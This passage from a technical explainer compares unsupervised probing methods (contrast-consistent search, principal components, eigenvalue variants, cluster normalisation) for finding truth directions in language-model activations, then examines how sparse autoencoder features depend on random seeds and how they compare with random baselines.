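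The random probes' 0.60 is not directly comparable with the 0.71 of CCS because they use different activations. The random probes use the last token of the prompt, before any answer, while CCS and the top principal component method use the answer tokens of contrast pairs. The trained scores also come from an earlier layer, selected separately for each probe. A fair baseline for CCS would use random directions on the same centred pairs at the same layer.

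The table does show how much the unsupervised methods depend on salience. With mixed formats, CCS fell to 0.51 and the top principal component method to 0.54, while the difference between class averages still reached 0.74. Information about truth was still present, but differences in format had presumably become more prominent. Adding Bob's examples to the training data also hurt both unsupervised methods, even though the sign choice in that test used correct labels. In one case, Llama-2 with the name last, CCS scored 0.23, well below chance. The same probe would have scored 0.77 if the sign choice had used Bob's hard sums.

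## Does removing the random start solve the problem?

Some unsupervised probes have no random start, or have one that doesn't affect the result, so they return the same direction every time they are run on the same activations. But many features differ within the contrast pairs, and which one the probe finds still depends mostly on salience.

### How close the top principal component comes to CCS

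The top principal component method needs no random start, because linear algebra gives the direction of greatest variance exactly, up to its sign. In the 2022 experiments the method averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS.

In *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, Emmons (2023) attributes almost all of CCS's performance to building the contrast pairs, because standard methods do about as well once they have the pairs. He had repeatedly heard other researchers attribute its success to the other part of the method, the search for a logically consistent direction.

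The one large gap was on T0, which these averages exclude, where CCS led by about 12 points. The top principal component method has more in common with the CCS loss than its description suggests. With z+ and z− again standing for the scores of the two texts, the method maximises

mean (z+ − z−)² = mean(z+²) + mean(z−²) − 2·mean(z+·z−)

The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which is roughly what the confidence loss rewards. The last term adds to the total when the two texts of a pair have opposite scores, roughly as the consistency loss rewards. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* points out this correspondence. The near-tie therefore shows only that the CCS loss adds little to what the variance of the differences already contains, not that consistency is useless.

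Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of the two methods directly. In every case, CCS and the top principal component agreed on more questions than two independent classifiers with the same accuracies would. This is a low bar, since two probes that struggle with the same difficult questions would also pass it. More telling is their comparison across the layers of Chinchilla. With normal prompts, the top principal component and k-means did as well as CCS or better overall, and at the layer used for the main experiments their results varied less from seed to seed. (Neither is strictly free of seeds in these experiments. K-means starts from random centres, and the software approximates the principal components with a randomised algorithm.)

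### Measuring consistency relative to size

The two size terms in the formula are also a weakness. A direction along which the activations vary a lot can be selected even if the activations for the two texts in each pair shift the same way along it. Schouten and Bloem designed their eigenvalue methods to avoid this.

Write v for mean(z+² + z−²), the overall size of the scores, and c for mean(z+·z−). Then

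mean (z+ + z−)² = v + 2c

mean (z+ − z−)² = v − 2c

Relative consistency requires the first quantity to be small compared with v. Schouten and Bloem measure this in two ways:

- The difference version subtracts v, which leaves 2c, and looks for the θ of length one that makes 2c as negative as possible.
- The ratio version divides by v, which gives 1 + 2c/v, and makes that as small as possible. The ratio is 0 if the scores are always opposite, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are always equal.

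Suppose the methods had to choose among three directions, with these invented numbers:

| Direction | v | 2c | Variation of the differences, v − 2c | Ratio, 1 + 2c/v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient feature that both texts tend to share | 20 | 8 | 12 | 1.4 |
| Truth | 4 | −4 | 8 | 0 |
| Opposite scores, but almost no variation | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |

The top principal component method picks the shared feature, because 12 is the largest variation. The difference version picks truth, because −4 is the most negative value of 2c. The ratio version cannot distinguish truth from the direction with almost no variation, since both have a ratio of 0.

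This is an eigenvalue problem because 2c equals θᵀMθ, where M is the average of x+x−ᵀ + x−x+ᵀ over the pairs. An eigenvector of M is a vector that M simply multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. The best θ is the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. From here on, eigenvalues are given with their signs reversed, so a large positive one means that the two texts get strongly opposite scores. One calculation returns a complete set of directions at right angles to each other, ranked by how strongly the pairs contrast along them, whereas CCS returns only one direction.

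"Truth direction" can mean the direction that best divides true texts from false ones, or the direction in which an activation would have to move for the model to treat a false text as true. The two can differ when truth is correlated with other features. Schouten and Bloem tried to separate them by basing the search for the first on the sums z+ + z− and the search for the second on the differences z+ − z−. But subtracting v leaves 2c in one case and −2c in the other, so both searches return the same list in opposite order. Dividing by v has the same effect, and they report that the attempt failed.

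The ratio version has a particular problem with small datasets. By the earlier counting argument, when there are few pairs and many dimensions, almost any labelling has some θ that gives exactly opposite scores. These directions all have a ratio of 0, so the ratio version's answer is arbitrary without a safeguard, such as discarding directions with little variance. The difference version is less prone to this problem because it takes size into account, but this also means it still favours salient features, as doubling the size of a feature quadruples its eigenvalue.

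### Accuracy without a seed

Schouten and Bloem tried both versions on the nine datasets and the Llama-2 layer where CCS accuracy had varied by over 40 points between seeds.

| Accuracy (%), answer token / period token | CCS, median seed | Top principal component | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 / 92 | 100 / 56 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 94 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 98 / 99 |
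| Cities and countries | 99 / 98 | 99 / 51 | 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 / 93 | 94 / 53 | 94 / 93 | 94 / 93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 / 88 | 87 / 87 | 87 / 89 | 87 / 88 |
| ent_bank | 86 / 93 | 82 / 86 | 84 / 89 | 86 / 90 |
| snli | 86 / 85 | 77 / 81 | 82 / 87 | 73 / 87 |
| COPA | 55 / 47 | 54 / 49 | 53 / 48 | 52 / 47 |
| RTE | 50 / 57 | 49 / 58 | 50 / 58 | 50 / 56 |

On the five datasets where CCS was stable, both eigenvalue methods come within 2 points of its median. On the other four, they score between the worst and the best CCS seed. For snli at the answer token, the difference version scores 82%, far above a failed CCS run but below the median run, and the ratio version scores 73%. On ent_bank at the period token, either version avoids the risk of a 48% score but scores 3 or 4 points below the median CCS seed. The eigenvalue methods don't help on COPA and RTE, where they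 also score close to chance.

The top principal component method does much worse than the others at the period token on comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews. It is near chance on all three, while the difference version scores at least 93% on each. A later component captured the answer in each case. The fourth reached 94% on comparisons, and the second reached 97% on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews. Something else varied more within the pairs than the answer did, as in the invented example. The near-tie of 2022 therefore does not hold everywhere, even at neighbouring tokens of the same texts.

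VINC, from EleutherAI, splits the top principal component's objective into separate terms, one of which rewards opposite scores within pairs. It also adds a term for paraphrase invariance, on the grounds that a consistent person gives about the same credence to statements with similar meanings. The result is still an eigenvalue problem. The added term should penalise features that depend on wording, but probably not an opinion that appears in every paraphrase of the prompt.

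*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* proposes the midpoint-displacement loss, which uses the sums and differences of each pair's activations and has an adjustable setting. At one value of this setting, the trained probe has nearly the same weights as a CCS probe. At another, it seems to have higher test accuracy than CCS, though Fry and colleagues call this result tentative. This is further evidence that CCS is a particular compromise between sums and differences, and not an especially good one. But choosing the setting by test accuracy would require labels.

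### What the first eigenvector found in COPA

Each COPA item has a premise and two possible causes or effects, and each text in a pair contains a different one. CCS and the eigenvalue methods usually did no better than guessing. Two eigenvalues stood out from the rest, so Schouten and Bloem examined both corresponding directions.

They began with the texts that had the most extreme scores along the direction with the largest eigenvalue. For the premise that a host served dinner to his guests, the text with "His guests went hungry" as the chosen effect scores 3.2, and the text with "His guests were gracious" scores −2.3. For the premise that a smoke alarm went off, the text with burning the dinner as the chosen cause scores 3.1, and the text with lighting a candle scores −2.2. For a shirt that shrank, the text with pouring bleach on it as the cause scores 1.7, and the text with putting it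 in the dryer scores −2.2.

The unpleasant events score high whether they are the right answer (burning the dinner) or the wrong one (pouring bleach), so the direction does not track which cause is more plausible. When neither option is much more unpleasant than the other, both scores are near zero. For a driver who pushed the gas pedal, the texts about the car accelerating and a car door opening score 0.04 and 0.33. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the pairs differ in sentiment as well as in truth, and that sentiment is the stronger contrast. They inferred this from reading examples and did not measure how well the direction classifies sentiment, but the examples fit the explanation well.

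The direction with the second-largest eigenvalue predicts the correct answer with 70% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best of 30 CCS seeds. This difference doesn't show that the eigenvector beats the best seed, since the standard error would be about 3 points with, for instance, 200 test questions. But the result makes it likely that Llama-2 represents the answer and that the other CCS runs missed it. The second principal component does about as well, at 71%, so on this dataset the improvement comes from looking beyond the first direction, with either method.

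A researcher without labels would not know to prefer the second direction. Here the alternative was easy to recognise as sentiment because people can read a few COPA items and see what the high-scoring ones have in common. That is much harder if the probe is supposed to reveal something its users don't already understand.

### Flat spectra and unstable runs

The list of eigenvalues, or spectrum, helps explain why some datasets gave such different CCS results. On Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue is clearly larger than the others. The spectrum is flatter on COPA, meaning the values are closer together, and flatter still on snli. Schouten and Bloem report that CCS is less reliable on the datasets with flatter spectra.

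Power iteration shows why this would happen. Early CCS training resembles it when the differences form a single cloud. Each round of power iteration multiplies θ by a matrix, which increases the weight on the leading direction relative to the second direction by the ratio of their eigenvalues. Suppose θ starts with ten times more weight on the second direction. If the leading eigenvalue is five times larger, the leading direction has more weight after two rounds. If it is only 10% larger, this takes 25 rounds. By then, CCS may have settled on a division of the questions, because pairs with confident scores contribute little to further training. The random start therefore matters most when the two eigenvalues are close.

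Choosing the top eigenvector removes the dependence on a random seed, but the result can still be unstable when the two largest eigenvalues are close. Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues 1.1 and 1.0 along two axes, and a slightly different sample of questions adds 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries. The top eigenvector then turns by 32 degrees. With eigenvalues of 5 and 1, the same change turns it by only 1.4 degrees. When the eigenvalues are close, rerunning the calculation on the same questions therefore gives the same answer every time, even though a different sample could give a noticeably different one. Detecting this instability requires resampling the questions.

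The evidence linking spectra to instability is a visual comparison of nine datasets at one layer of one model, with no threshold for how steep a spectrum should be. The spectra also come from the answer token, whereas ent_bank was unstable at the period token. A steep spectrum means only that a single feature dominates the contrast within the pairs, and that feature may not be truth.

### When every method follows Alice

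A different feature dominates in Farquhar and colleagues' explicit-opinion experiment. Each prompt introduces Alice as an expert at judging film reviews and says that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. After the review, the prompt gives Alice's judgement of it, randomly set to positive or negative. The question "What do you think?" follows, and the two texts of the pair end in opposite answers.

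CCS, the top principal component and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately on Chinchilla but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. Every seed and all three methods found the same feature, so a test of stability alone would count this as a success. A plot of the activations showed a smaller division by sentiment within each of the two groups defined by Alice's opinion, so the activations still encoded the sentiment.

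Stating Alice's opinion once was enough to make the probes track it in Chinchilla and T5-11B. In T5-FLAN-XXL, the opinion had to be repeated several times, and even then the CCS results tended to vary with the seed. Using a different layer of Chinchilla did not help.

The probes may detect something simpler than an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the feature could be whether the prompt contains the same word twice, with "positive" after Alice's name and again at the end. That would weaken the claim that the probes found a simulated character's belief, but the probes would still have failed to find the sentiment.

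These distractions affect other models less. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports that on Mistral-7B, the top principal component classifies sentiment with 68% accuracy despite the stated opinion. The paper also repeats the test in which Alice answers wrongly about companies. Her examples reduced the model's zero-shot accuracy from 96% to 39%, but the top principal component still classified all the company examples correctly, as one would hope from a probe. The paper suggests that Chinchilla behaved differently because it is ten times larger and represents Alice's bias more clearly. Mallen and Belrose also found that probes usually recover the correct answer even when the model's output is wrong, especially in the middle layers. Seed-free methods can therefore work well when the correct answer is the most salient difference within the pairs.

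### Cluster normalisation

If a distracting feature is more salient than truth, researchers can remove it before looking for a direction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, does this by extending mean-centring.

Alice's opinion is the same in both texts of a pair, but the final answer matches her opinion in only one of them, and ordinary centring does not remove a feature that tracks this match.

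Among the reviews that Alice calls positive, every "positive" text matches her opinion and every "negative" text does not. If a match adds 1.5 to an activation along some dimension and a mismatch subtracts 1.5, all the "positive" texts in this group have a value of 1.5 there, and subtracting their average leaves zero. The difference between true and false texts remains, as it does in ordinary centring, provided that about half the reviews in the group really are favourable.

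The method finds such groups without being told about Alice:

1. It averages the two activations of each pair. Whatever has opposite values in the two texts, including truth, should cancel.
2. It sorts these averages into clusters with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, it centres and rescales the "positive" and the "negative" activations separately.

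Researchers can then train CCS or compute the top principal component as usual. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues tested the finished probes on held-out data with ordinary centring, so that the probes would have to work without the clusters. On Mistral-7B, the results were:

| Accuracy (%) | CCS, ordinary centring | CCS, clusters | Top principal component, ordinary centring | Top principal component, clusters | Supervised ceiling |
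|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, professor prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Clustering recovers much of the accuracy lost to random words, though CCS and the top principal component both remain well below the supervised ceiling. In the test with Alice's opinion, clustering raises accuracy by 21 points for CCS but only 1 point for the top principal component. Results for the other five models are broadly similar, with smaller gains for stated opinions than for random words, but Phi-2's probes did worse with clustering in the opinion test.

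The last two rows come from a dataset of true and false claims, many based on common misconceptions. The professor prompt adds instructions to take each claim literally and not to fall for myths, and attributes the answers to a Professor Smith. With this prompt, the top principal component rises from 66% to 79%, while the supervised ceiling stays at 81%. The activations apparently contain the answer to about the same extent under both prompts, but the wording changes how prominent it is. Clustering makes no difference because there is no distracting feature to remove. Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar sensitivity on TruthfulQA, where the plain prompt particularly hurt the top principal component and k-means. So even without a random seed, a researcher can get a different answer by changing the prompt, and has no principled way to decide which prompt to use.

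Cluster normalisation also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the answer, which the paper lists as a possible limitation. With film reviews, for example, both texts of a pair contain the same review, so its sentiment could remain in the average. If the clusters separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, every "positive" text in a cluster would have the same truth value, and centring within the cluster would remove the information about truth. The results in the table suggest that this did not happen to any great extent on Mistral-7B.

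A distraction that is correlated with the truth causes a milder version of the same problem. If Alice were right about 90% of the reviews, the truth parts of the "positive" texts in her positive group, coded as +1 and −1, would average 0.8, and centring would leave 36% of their original variance. The experiments assign her opinion at random, which is the most favourable case for the method.

### Harder tests in 2026

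In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, the top principal component and several other methods on distractions closer to real use. The tests with distracting features all used Llama 3.1 8B.

One set uses the mathematics problems of GSM8K. Each prompt contains a correct and an incorrect solution, and the method has to decide which is better. Canavan and colleagues then added one of three features at random, independently of which solution was correct:

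- **Sycophancy.** The user is unsure but mentions that a professor gave a particular answer, which matches one of the solutions.
- **Punctuation.** One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- **Tense.** One solution is in the past or future tense.

Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy under sycophancy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 when the tense was altered. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. They did not measure salience separately, so this remains a hypothesis, but the results are what one would expect from the experiments with Alice.

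Two further datasets already contain competing features, so nothing had to be added. LIAR contains political statements labelled for factual correctness and political stance, which are uncorrelated. When the question was about stance, every method's answers matched stance better than correctness. When it was about correctness, most methods' answers still matched stance better. For Civil Comments, which contains comments from news sites, the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit. All but one of the methods gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The exception was a prompting method that feeds the model's own earlier answers back to it as examples. The wording of the question therefore had less influence than one might expect on which feature the probes found.

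Canavan and colleagues also combined many directions, adding up the weighted scores of 128 or 256 random probes, or of the same number of leading principal components. They set the weights in two ways.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. This stops the probes from cancelling out, but if most random probes weakly reflect the same salient feature, reversing the ones that disagree biases the ensemble towards that feature, whether or not it is truth.

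The other scheme weights each probe by how well it does on an easy labelled task of comparing the sizes of numbers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on this task counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. This gives the ensemble some information about which feature is wanted, but the method is no longer unsupervised.

When the prompt asked for correctness on LIAR, only ensembles of principal components gave answers that matched correctness at least as well as stance. As on COPA, the leading component was the wrong one and later components helped. On Civil Comments, however, the ensembles mostly followed toxicity, like the other probes.

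Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top principal component under sycophancy, in contrast to the 21-point gain for CCS on Mistral-7B. This may be because Alice's opinion is always one of two words, which may produce two clear clusters, while the professor's answer is a different number in each problem. The model has to work out which solution that number supports, and the averaged activations may not form clusters that match the supported solution.

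Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of correct and incorrect solutions in the training data, which mean-centring relies on. Centring should remove truth when the solutions are all correct or all incorrect. Both CCS and the top principal component did much worse, as expected, when every solution was correct, but they did about as well as on balanced data, or better, when every solution was incorrect.

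In a more practical test, the methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. No method that used those data achieved an AUROC above 0.75. CCS had reached 0.75 on balanced data with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A probe trained only on labelled number comparisons reached 0.67 with that version and 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version.

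## Do sparse autoencoders depend on their starting values too?

CCS finds one direction in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is an unsupervised model that finds thousands at once, without labels or contrast pairs, and its training also starts from random weights. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list z of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

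z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The function f either sets negative values to zero (ReLU) or keeps only the k largest values (TopK). Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and the corresponding column of W_dec, written d, is the direction that this feature adds to the output. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. In the classic version, training minimises the average of

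‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most features towards zero. TopK versions limit the number of active features directly, so they need no penalty.

### Two useless autoencoders

If the penalty λ is too strong, every feature stays at zero. To see when this happens, let r be the activation minus the average activation, and suppose that d has length one. Activating one feature with strength z changes the loss by

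−2z(d·r) + z² + λz

Since d·r is at most ‖r‖, this can't be negative when λ is at least 2‖r‖. The same bound holds when several features are active at once. If the activation furthest from the average is 10 units away, leaving all features off is best for any λ of 20 or more. The output is then the constant b_dec, whose best value is the average activation.

This failure is easy to spot because researchers usually report explained variance, which is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and 0 when the autoencoder always outputs the average. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) includes a probable example. One configuration on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of 0.000 and an accuracy of 0.500 on a two-way classification test, as a constant output would.

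The derivation needs decoder directions of fixed length. Otherwise, training could halve every z and double every d, which leaves the output unchanged but halves the penalty.

With no effective sparsity, an autoencoder can simply copy its input. Any number equals its positive part minus its negative part:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Two features per entry are therefore enough to copy an activation perfectly. Activations in the language model Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so 4,608 features would be enough, and Korznikov and colleagues use 73,728. The same method works along any set of perpendicular axes, including randomly chosen ones.

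The experiments here limit the number of features active at once to between 80 and 320, which rules out the copying solution because it needs about 2,304. Sparsity penalties can allow many more active features than these limits do. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), the ReLU autoencoder with the weakest penalty on the same model had about 1,290 active at a time, more than half as many as the copying solution.

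An autoencoder with the right sparsity can still learn the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the same number of features and the same sparsity. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features per batch instead of per text, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all the designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well with mostly wrong features, much as a CCS probe can reach a low loss by detecting "Banana".

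### How the start shapes the features

Researchers call a feature dead if it is zero on every text. A dead feature has no effect on the output, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for its weights. If a feature's random starting values make it dead, it may never recover. In some current setups, dead features are rare (0.1% in Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoders), so they can't explain most of the differences between seeds.

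The relation between the encoder and the decoder at the start of training also matters. Many implementations use a tied start, in which each feature's decoder direction d is a copy of its encoder direction. Suppose an activation has squared length 100, and a feature whose encoder direction has length one has value z = 2 on it. With a tied start, adding 2d to a reconstruction of zero reduces the squared error from 100 to 96. If d is instead an unrelated random direction of length one, it is nearly at right angles to the activation, and the error rises to about 104. The quickest way to reduce the loss is then to reduce the feature's value, which may leave the feature dead.

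*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) compared tied and untied starts on images of handwritten digits. With untied starts, 3.6% of features had a decoder direction that closely resembled one from another seed. With tied starts the figure was 48%, but those runs also fixed the length of the decoder directions, so the tied start may not account for the whole increase.

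Training then builds on the random start. Each step moves d by an amount proportional to

mean(z·(x − x̂))

Training updates a sparse autoencoder's feature only on texts where the feature is already active. Its random starting values determine which texts those are at first, and the feature moves towards whatever the autoencoder has not yet reconstructed in them. CCS strengthens its first guesses in a similar way.

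Features may not move far from their random starting values during training. In one autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues examined, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions were still close to their starts. At 10%, their cosine similarities with those starts were concentrated near 0.8. If two features from different seeds each keep a similarity of 0.8 with their own start, and the remaining component of each, with length 0.6, points towards the same target, their similarity to each other is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. They would look like different features even though they were approaching the same one.

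### How many features recur with another seed?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this by training TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. All runs used the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order and differed only in the seed.

Two autoencoders can contain the same features in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair up the features before comparing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both runs and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

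Only 42% of the features were shared between the first two seeds. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features, the share was 30%.

Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average run appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of recurring, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore recur in nearly every run and others in hardly any.

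The overlap also depends on the autoencoder's design and training. It was lower for autoencoders with more features or more active features, and higher after longer training. ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had more overlap than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had reported more than 90%.

A shared seed can also make features look more universal than they are. Paulo and Belrose report that another team matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using a public collection of autoencoders. The collection's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in it had started from the same seed.

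The same caution probably applies to Ghosh and colleagues, who compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With BatchTopK, the shared fraction rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data. Of the three matched pairs they print as examples, two have the same index in both autoencoders. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from independent values, so they probably started from the same ones. Autoencoders trained from independent seeds might therefore overlap even less.

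### Are the unstable features important?

The main defence of the method is that features that don't recur across seeds contribute little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is based on 96 TopK autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between.

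This figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because it counts features whose decoder directions match, even if their encoders don't. In Jedryszek and Crook's digit experiment with tied starts, 48% of features matched by decoder direction, but under 2% also met the stricter rule that includes the encoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less than half as often, and automatic descriptions of them mentioned substrings more than three times as often. But Paulo and Belrose found that some features not shared between runs had clear meanings, so a feature that matters little for reconstruction on average can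 still be the one a researcher needs. One such feature responded to common words in legal and formal language, and its description predicted its activity well.

Unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one seed finds features along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another finds

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

These three directions are also at right angles to each other and cover the same space. But no feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would count all of them as unshared. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this kind of ambiguity. One seed's unstable features lay largely in the subspace spanned by another seed's unstable features. Some of that overlap is expected, because each subspace had an effective size of about 60% of all the dimensions. Better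 evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions from one seed worked nearly as well on another.

Researchers can also make the features more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many seeds, kept the ones that recurred most often, and trained briefly starting from those. The resulting autoencoders reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

Jedryszek and Crook instead penalised large weights, which raised the strictly shared fraction of live features on Pythia-70M from under 2% to about 35%. At one sparsity setting, however, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features remained live. If the percentages apply there, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 features would learn similar features.

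### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Even a stable feature may not reflect anything the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training autoencoders on networks with random weights. Their paper, first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, is now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

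They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the trained version of each with three random versions. The first had the weights from before training. For the second, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained vectors that represent individual tokens. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that a token never had the same vector twice.

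The main measure was automated interpretability. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and describes the feature, and a model then uses that description to predict where the feature is active in other texts. Heap and colleagues used two versions of this test: in "fuzzing", the model judges whether the highlighted words activate the feature, and in "detection", it judges whether a whole passage does.

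Neither version reliably separated the trained networks from the random ones, particularly in larger models, while the noise control scored close to chance on fuzzing. Explained variance and the similarity between original and rebuilt activations also did not clearly separate the trained and random networks.

Some of the features printed in the paper help explain this. In a network with its original random weights, one feature was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant people who teach or sports shoes. A description that mentions the word predicts well when this feature is active, but the network has not learned what the word means. Even a random network gives the same token a consistent starting vector, which is enough for an autoencoder to find features for single words.

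A measure of how many different tokens activate a feature did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, which is 0 bits if only one token activates it and 3 bits if eight tokens do so equally. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. It was generally lower in random networks and did not rise in the same way. Entropy alone does not measure quality, since the noise control also had high entropy. The features that distinguished trained networks had both high entropy and accurate descriptions.

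Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can't establish that autoencoders have found what trained networks learned, not that autoencoders miss it. They also cite two earlier comparisons in which trained networks did clearly better, one with one-layer language models and one with models of chess games.

### Trained autoencoders against partly random ones

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but limited how far part of the autoencoder could move from its random starting values, while the rest trained normally. One baseline freezes the decoder directions, and another freezes the encoder directions. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its starting direction remains at least 0.8.

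These results are for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features. "Classification" uses the single feature that best separates a concept such as sentiment or topic. "Editing" tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| | Explained variance | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
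| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that the usual tests therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

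No single baseline equals the trained autoencoder on every measure. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, so "match" overstates the result. Across 30 comparisons covering two designs and three layers, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on classification and 20 on editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because training can change its directions substantially. A unit-length direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned in training. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

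The fully frozen versions are better evidence. A frozen encoder is much like a set of 73,728 random probes, and the classification test uses labels to pick the best of them. Random probes can be accurate when a concept is salient. The frozen encoder's score of 0.64 is therefore a fairer reference point than 0.50.

The editing results on the other two layers mean little, because every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the one that had apparently collapsed to a constant output. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since the test averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others.

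Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method, and the evidence supports little more than that. Training clearly improves reconstruction, but high scores on the other tests are weak evidence of learned features unless a random baseline scores much lower.

### What is different from a truth probe

Training fixes the sign of each decoder direction in a sparse autoencoder, because reversing the direction would make the reconstruction worse. The autoencoder's loss is also more useful than the CCS loss for comparing seeds, since accurate reconstruction is part of an autoencoder's purpose, whereas a low CCS loss is not a goal in itself.

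Disagreement between seeds is also less of a problem for autoencoders than for CCS, because two autoencoders with different features can both be useful, while two CCS probes that give opposite answers about companies can't both be right. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

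Dependence on starting values becomes a problem again when someone needs one particular feature. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features to verify, for example, that it will never lie. If an autoencoder doesn't find a feature, that would be weak evidence that the model lacks it, just as one failed CCS run is weak evidence about what a model represents. Repeating the run also helps less than it does with CCS. Three CCS runs on the snli dataset would probably include a successful one, but a feature that appears in 5% of autoencoders would require training 45 of them for a 90% chance of finding it.

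## Which controls separate real structure from artefacts?

A CCS probe that scores 88% on a new dataset may have found what the model represents as true, but a lucky seed, a very salient feature or the wording of the questions could produce the same score. Distinguishing these explanations takes several controls, because a control that rules out one usually doesn't rule out the others.

### Checks on the probe

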